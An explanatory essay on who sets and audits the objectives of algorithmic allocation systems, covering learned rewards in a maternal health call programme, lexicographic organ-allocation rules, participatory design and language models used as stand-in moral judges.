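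Both studies asked members of the public about imaginary patients. Health workers who ration calls every week might answer more consistently, or at least have firmer habits. A programme could check this fairly easily by repeating a few comparisons on different days without warning. If a manager gave different answers, she could look at both and decide which she stood by.

### Reasoning that fixed weights miss

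Many systems that learn moral preferences assume that people add up factors with fixed weights. Interviews by Keswani and colleagues suggest that many people don't. Half of the 20 participants used cut-offs or otherwise counted a factor unevenly. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others thought waiting time mattered only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

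Suppose an expert gives a patient 0 points for having no children and 1 point for having one or more. A linear model fitted to her scores for equal numbers of patients with zero, one and two children would add 0.5 points per child. Suppose she also gives 0.4 points for ten extra years of life. She would give a kidney to a parent of one who would gain ten more years than a parent of two. The model would choose the parent of two, because it adds 0.5 points for the second child.

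Participants also weighed factors differently depending on the circumstances. One participant gave waiting time more weight in one comparison than in another because the patients in the first were more alike in other ways. Four people changed their minds during the interview. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then used it as a sign of quality of life. Most participants said that weighing the factors was close to what they were trying to do, but none of those asked could give precise weights.

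More flexible models can represent cut-offs and shifting weights. WHIRL can already do this in a sense, because it gives each woman her own reward. People's explanations also may not match how they really decided. Several participants confused their own approach with the policy they would recommend.

### Models that beat the judges they copy

A model that misses much of a person's reasoning can still be more accurate than the person. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg took a group of clinicians who had diagnosed patients from a personality test and fitted a linear model to each clinician's diagnoses. The models' diagnoses were usually more accurate than the clinicians' own. Another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, later drew attention to the same pattern in predictions of students' grades.

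The likely explanation is that the model keeps the judge's general approach and drops the daily variation. If the judge's departures from the model are pure noise, then

judge's accuracy = model's accuracy × judge's consistency

Accuracy here is the correlation between ratings and the true outcome, and consistency is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model's. If a judge had an accuracy of 0.4 and a consistency of 0.8, the model's accuracy would be 0.5.

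This is a good argument for learning from experts whose judgement is inconsistent, but it fails if their departures from simple rules reflect knowledge that the model lacks. In the St. Louis homelessness records, caseworkers' departures seemed to do somewhat better than chance, so a model that removed them as noise would have lost useful information.

Goldberg could also check each diagnosis against another source, but no such check exists for how much one mother's listening should count compared with another's. His finding therefore supports using models to predict who will respond to a call (w). For D, it shows only that a model can be more consistent than a person, and a model can consistently apply a bad value.

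Dawes also showed that the exact weights often matter little. When he put all the factors on the same scale and weighted them equally, he often predicted outcomes at least as well as a model of the judge did. The next table shows how closely an expert's scores would match equal-weight scores if she gave one of two factors twice the weight of the other.

| Correlation between the factors | Correlation between her scores and equal-weight scores |
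|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 0.87 |
| −0.8 | 0.71 |

When the factors in a score tend to occur together, doubling the weight of one hardly changes the scores. This counts in favour of simple formulas such as ARMMAN's risk score, which weights three disadvantages equally. The three probably overlap, so weights learned from experts might produce much the same ranking.

Weights matter much more when the factors conflict, as they do when the sickest patients are not those with the most years to gain. People also argue most about fairness in these cases. Equal weights also don't protect against a badly built formula, such as the repaired reward for high-risk mothers.

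### Ranking goals instead of weighing them

Some people don't trade off their goals. One interview participant said they put years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. This is a *lexicographic* rule, named after dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties.

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) presents LORI, a method that infers such an order from decisions. The researchers applied it to liver allocation in the United States, using 4,070 patients and 3,942 donated organs. They described each possible match by need (how long the patient would live without a transplant) and benefit (how many extra days the patient would gain from that organ). They fitted two ordered reward functions with LORI and, for comparison, a single reward function with T-REX, an established method.

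An order of goals is easier to discuss than a list of weights. A committee can debate whether need should come before benefit, but would struggle to debate whether need should count 1.7 times as much as benefit. For the same reason, a manager may find an order of goals easier to correct.

The liver data are weaker evidence about anyone's values than their size suggests. The roughly 2.45 million comparisons come from fewer than 4,000 separate decisions, because each organ supplied about 620 of them. These decisions were made in a national system that combines official rules with clinicians' choices, so the inferred order may not match what anyone involved believes. Need and benefit also overlap, as they do in the British score.

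Lexicographic rules also have a technical problem. Two patients almost never have exactly the same need, so a strict rule would almost never use the second goal. A practical rule has to treat small differences as ties, but then it can rank patient A above B, B above C, and C above A. Suppose need comes first, differences of up to 60 days count as ties, and benefit breaks the ties.

| Patient | Days expected without a transplant | Days gained from a transplant |
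|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 900 |
| B | 250 | 1,000 |
| C | 300 | 1,100 |

B beats A because their need is close and B gains more. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because A's need is greater by 100 days. No single score can reproduce these choices, so no ordinary reward function can either. Sorting patients into fixed bands, such as under and over 250 days, would remove this cycle, but then a difference of one day could decide who gets the liver.

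## Who sets the objective and who can check it

Even if a learned reward captures an expert's values perfectly, someone has to decide that her values should count. In the maternal health programme, one service call manager gives WHIRL its directive, ARMMAN sets the thresholds behind the risk score, and researchers chose the rule for reassigning calls. Mothers consent to join the programme but have no say in its priorities. To challenge those priorities, they or someone acting for them would need to be able to examine the objective.

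### Reading a formula, a floor and 4,254 numbers

With a published formula, an outsider can change one fact about a patient and see how the score changes, which is how outside clinicians found the fault in the liver score's handling of cancer. The same test doesn't work on WHIRL's rewards. WHIRL learns two numbers for each of 2,127 mothers and assigns them to the individual rather than to her income or education, so editing a mother's recorded income would change neither number. To find out how income affects her priority, an auditor would have to rerun the whole process from the directive.

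The numbers are also easy to misread, because a high D may only make up for a weak response to calls, as it does for mother S. An auditor would learn more by multiplying each woman's D by her w and comparing the products within each risk group. If the products were nearly equal, the programme could explain its policy in one sentence, as close to a lottery among high-risk mothers who have stopped listening.

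A floor is much easier to read, but its wording affects who can check it. If the programme promises one call in every ten weeks, a mother can check from her own phone. If it promises a 5% chance of a call each week, she has a 60% chance of hearing nothing for ten weeks even when the programme keeps its word, and only someone with the programme's records could tell whether it had. The promise that mothers can check requires about 60 calls a week for 597 women, compared with about 30 for the other.

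What staff could tell a mother who asks why nobody has called also depends on the approach. Under the 0/1 reward, they could explain that a call seemed unlikely to change her listening, and she could reply that she now has her own phone. Under the ten-week promise, they could tell her when her call is due. Under WHIRL, they could say only that her learned reward and predicted response put her below the cut-off, so she would have little to dispute.

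### What the manager sees

Jain and colleagues rely on the what-if report to catch a mistaken directive. The manager can see which groups would lose calls, but the group totals don't show how calls are spread within a group. If all 710 calls over ten weeks went to the 597 high-risk mothers, the average would be 1.2 calls per mother, whether the calls reached all of them or only 209.

The simulation also uses the same predictions as the call list. If the model overestimates how well some mothers respond, the planner will call them too often and the report will show gains in listening that never happen. Comparing last period's report with how much mothers actually listened would reveal this error.

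Even a better report would leave some gaps hidden. ARMMAN doesn't collect data on caste or religion. This protects mothers' privacy, but it also means nobody can check directly whether calls differ by caste. A voluntary, anonymous survey of a sample of mothers could help without adding this information to the programme's records.

### Letting participants shape the objective

Some researchers would let the people affected by the objective help set it. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, argue that these people often know most about their own needs and have more reason to accept rules they helped to make. People who agree on a principle such as fairness may still disagree about how to measure it. Boston officials never adopted an algorithm for setting school start times. Its designers had tried to reduce racial disparities, but residents objected that it ignored constraints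 that mattered to them.

People may also care about how others fare, but allocation systems usually ask them only what they want for themselves. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, work out what would happen if planners asked about both. They borrow a standard model from behavioural economics:

value to a person = own benefit − α × (how far others are ahead of her) − β × (how far she is ahead of others)

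Each distance is an average over everyone else. Each person reports her own α and β, and the model assumes that she minds being behind at least as much as being ahead. The planner then maximises the sum of these values instead of the sum of benefits.

Suppose R and S share 100 calls, each worth 4 to R and 1 to S, and R's β is 0.2. The ordinary sum gives every call to R. The participatory result depends on S's α:

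| S's α | Value if R gets all 100 calls | Value if R gets 20 and S gets 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | **200** | 160 |
| 0.45 | 140 | **160** |

No other split beats the winner in either row, so a modest change in one woman's answer moves 80 calls and cuts the total benefit from 400 to 160.

The loss is so large here because the aversion to inequality is strong. Shirali and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss in total benefit grows in proportion to people's aversion and does not depend on the number of people. For two people with α and β at 0.05, the loss is at most 18%. By contrast, earlier researchers who studied guaranteed envy-free or proportional shares found that the worst-case loss approaches the whole benefit as the number of people grows.

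They also show that the gain, measured by participants' own values, can be arbitrarily large compared with the loss. This happens when people benefit almost equally, so that maximising the ordinary sum gives everything to someone with a tiny advantage. Sharing then barely reduces the sum and removes a large inequality. But the gain can never be negative, because it is measured by the objective that the new method maximises. It is a real gain only if the model describes people correctly and they answer honestly.

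One person's benefit can still fall by a factor close to the number of participants, even if everyone values the whole stock equally. That may be acceptable if she previously had nearly everything, but a planner should know about it.

These mathematical results apply to divisible goods, with benefits that add up and fairly mild aversion to inequality. Phone calls to mothers whose states change every week don't fit those conditions well. Participants also control only how much inequality matters, while the planner decides what counts as a benefit.

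### A vote on food donations

WeBuildAI gave participants more control and tested the idea with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors such as grocery shops to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose each recipient by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations.

Over a year, Lee and colleagues worked with 23 participants drawn from the staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. The process had five steps:

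1. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, local poverty and time since the last donation.
2. An algorithm estimated how much weight each participant gave each feature. Participants could also set the weights themselves.
3. Each participant looked at example decisions and chose the model that best reflected their views.
4. For every donation, each person's model ranked all the possible recipients. With ten options, first place earned nine points, second place eight, and last place none. This is called a Borda vote.
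5. Staff saw the recommended recipients with their points, their notable features and their average ranking from each group of participants.

When the researchers tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the staff had, and no less efficiently, as measured by the distance food travelled. Participants trusted it, and building the models revealed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. A test on past records can't show whether volunteers would have accepted all the new trips, but the study is still better evidence for participation than a mathematical model alone.

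The last step also makes the system easier to question than WHIRL. If volunteers rank a pantry low and recipient organisations rank it high, staff can see the disagreement and ask why.

### Who turns up, and what they want

Participation took four or five sessions, and only 15 of the 23 people completed them all, including just two of the six donors. Unless votes are weighted by group, such dropouts shift power to people who have time to take part. All but one of the participants were white, and the people who eat the food took no part. The researchers explain that these clients rarely know how food reaches a pantry and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them, so pantry staff spoke on their behalf. The equivalent in the maternal health programme would be asking call managers to speak for mothers.

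The label "participatory" is a poor guide to who had power over a system. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review of the field, found that practice varies widely and lacks shared principles.

Participants may also exaggerate. In the earlier example, S could get 80 calls by reporting an α of 0.45 when hers is 0.30. Economists can make honest answers the best choice by charging each person for the loss her answer causes others, but a charity can hardly charge poor mothers for health calls. ARMMAN could instead ask women who have recently finished the programme, since they know the service and no longer stand to gain a call.

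Majority rule can be a problem even when respondents answer honestly. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) draws on a survey about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom used to drink heavily, smoke or take drugs. Of the respondents, 67.6% gave the kidney to the other patient, 3.2% gave it to the patient with the past habit, and the rest chose to decide at random. Under majority rule, the patient with the past habit would never get the kidney in such a case, but would get it about 18% of the time if the rule followed one randomly chosen respondent each time.

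Respondents' answers also barely changed when the patient had no way of knowing about the health risk. A rule built from their votes would count against people from places with poor health information. Some would defend it as holding patients responsible, and others would call it prejudice. A programme meant to protect an unpopular group should probably set a minimum for that group before the vote, because the vote may not protect them.

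Lay participants also lack some relevant knowledge. A mother can't be expected to know w, how a call changes other women's listening, but data can estimate it. The question for participants is D, how much each woman's listening should matter. To answer it, they would still need some facts, such as how strongly listening affects health.

### Language models as substitute judges

A language model can judge thousands of cases overnight, which is faster than asking people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine models would stand in for people. According to Fetzer (2026), in a university news report on the study also titled *Who gets the kidney?*, the models chose between pairs of patients from earlier surveys whose respondents had no specified medical training.

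Models made the same choices as people when one patient had the stronger claim on every factor, but they often chose differently when factors conflicted. People generally put age ahead of drinking habits, while many models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or health. In other cases, models gave more weight to the years a patient would gain, while people gave more weight to time spent waiting.

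Models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 pairs of patients, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2–6.2% of each model's repeated answers. When offered a coin flip, people used it fairly often and models hardly ever did. Rewording the option, for example as a request for more information, made little difference.

Training language models on human decisions improved their predictions, but a decision tree did about as well and is usually much easier to inspect. After training on 3,960 choices by 132 people, the best language model's accuracy at predicting further choices rose from 58% to 77%, while a tree trained on the same choices reached 78%. When a coin flip was an option, the trained language models also missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which people were undecided.

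The models in that study are now old, and newer ones sometimes readily leave a choice to chance. Hosseini and colleagues gave the survey about past habits to 12 models in 19 configurations, and most chose a random draw almost every time. Models using extended reasoning favoured the patient without the habit in only 9.4% of answers. Their written reasoning often described the other patient as responsible for the habit but called this an unfair basis for allocation. Their choices therefore reflected a firm preference for equal chances rather than indecision, and most of the human respondents did not share that preference.

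In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) found that models gave similarly firm answers on a wider range of dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. They gave 50 cases to 25 American physicians and 12 models. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. When asked about each case ten times, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases. Its answers were no more varied on the cases that divided physicians. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one option.

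This doesn't show that models are more rigid than individual doctors, because each doctor answered each case only once. The concern is that one model could advise everyone. If doctors split 55 to 45 on a type of case, patients would receive both kinds of advice, and those who disagreed could seek a second opinion. With a single model, nearly all of them would receive the same advice. In an allocation system, a patient who would sometimes have been chosen might never be chosen.

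Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gave to four values: the patient's wishes, the patient's good, avoiding harm, and justice. Eight of the 12 models were within the range of the individual physicians. The other four gave the patient's wishes 6–13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These estimates are rough, because when other physicians relabelled which values each option served, the full ranking of values stayed the same for only two models.

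Language models are therefore poor substitutes for the people affected, but they could help find contested cases. A programme could run several models on the same cases and send those where the answers differ to a panel of people. It would also need to send some where the answers match, since the models may all give an answer that most people would reject. The Social Choice Language Model divides the work more safely, because its language model only proposes reward functions and a fixed rule chooses among them.

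### What an accountable record would contain

The record should let an outsider learn what the objective favours, who chose it and whether the programme followed it. Under any approach, it should show how the chances of getting help are spread across individuals, without identifying them. It should also explain how to challenge a decision and when the programme will next review the objective. The rest of the record's contents depend on the approach.

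| Approach | What else the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | The formula, the reason for each number, the alternatives considered, and D for each group |
| Fairness constraint | The level and time period, who chose them, how much of the budget they need, and every breach |
| Reward learned from a directive | The directive in the manager's own words, the rule for reassigning calls, the predictions used, the spread of D × w in each group, and an expiry date |
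| Participatory objective | Who was invited, who took part and who dropped out, what they were asked, the voting rule, and how each group ranked the options |
| Language model as judge | The model's version and full instructions, its answers to repeated questions, and how people divided on the same cases |

A learned reward needs an expiry date because its numbers suit only the predictions that WHIRL used to fit them.

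For WHIRL, the most useful entries are probably the directive and the reassignment rule, because mothers can debate whether to move calls to high-risk women, and whether to share those calls by lottery, without understanding any of the 4,254 numbers. Someone other than the manager who wrote the directive should also have to approve it, and a panel of women who have finished the programme would be a good choice.
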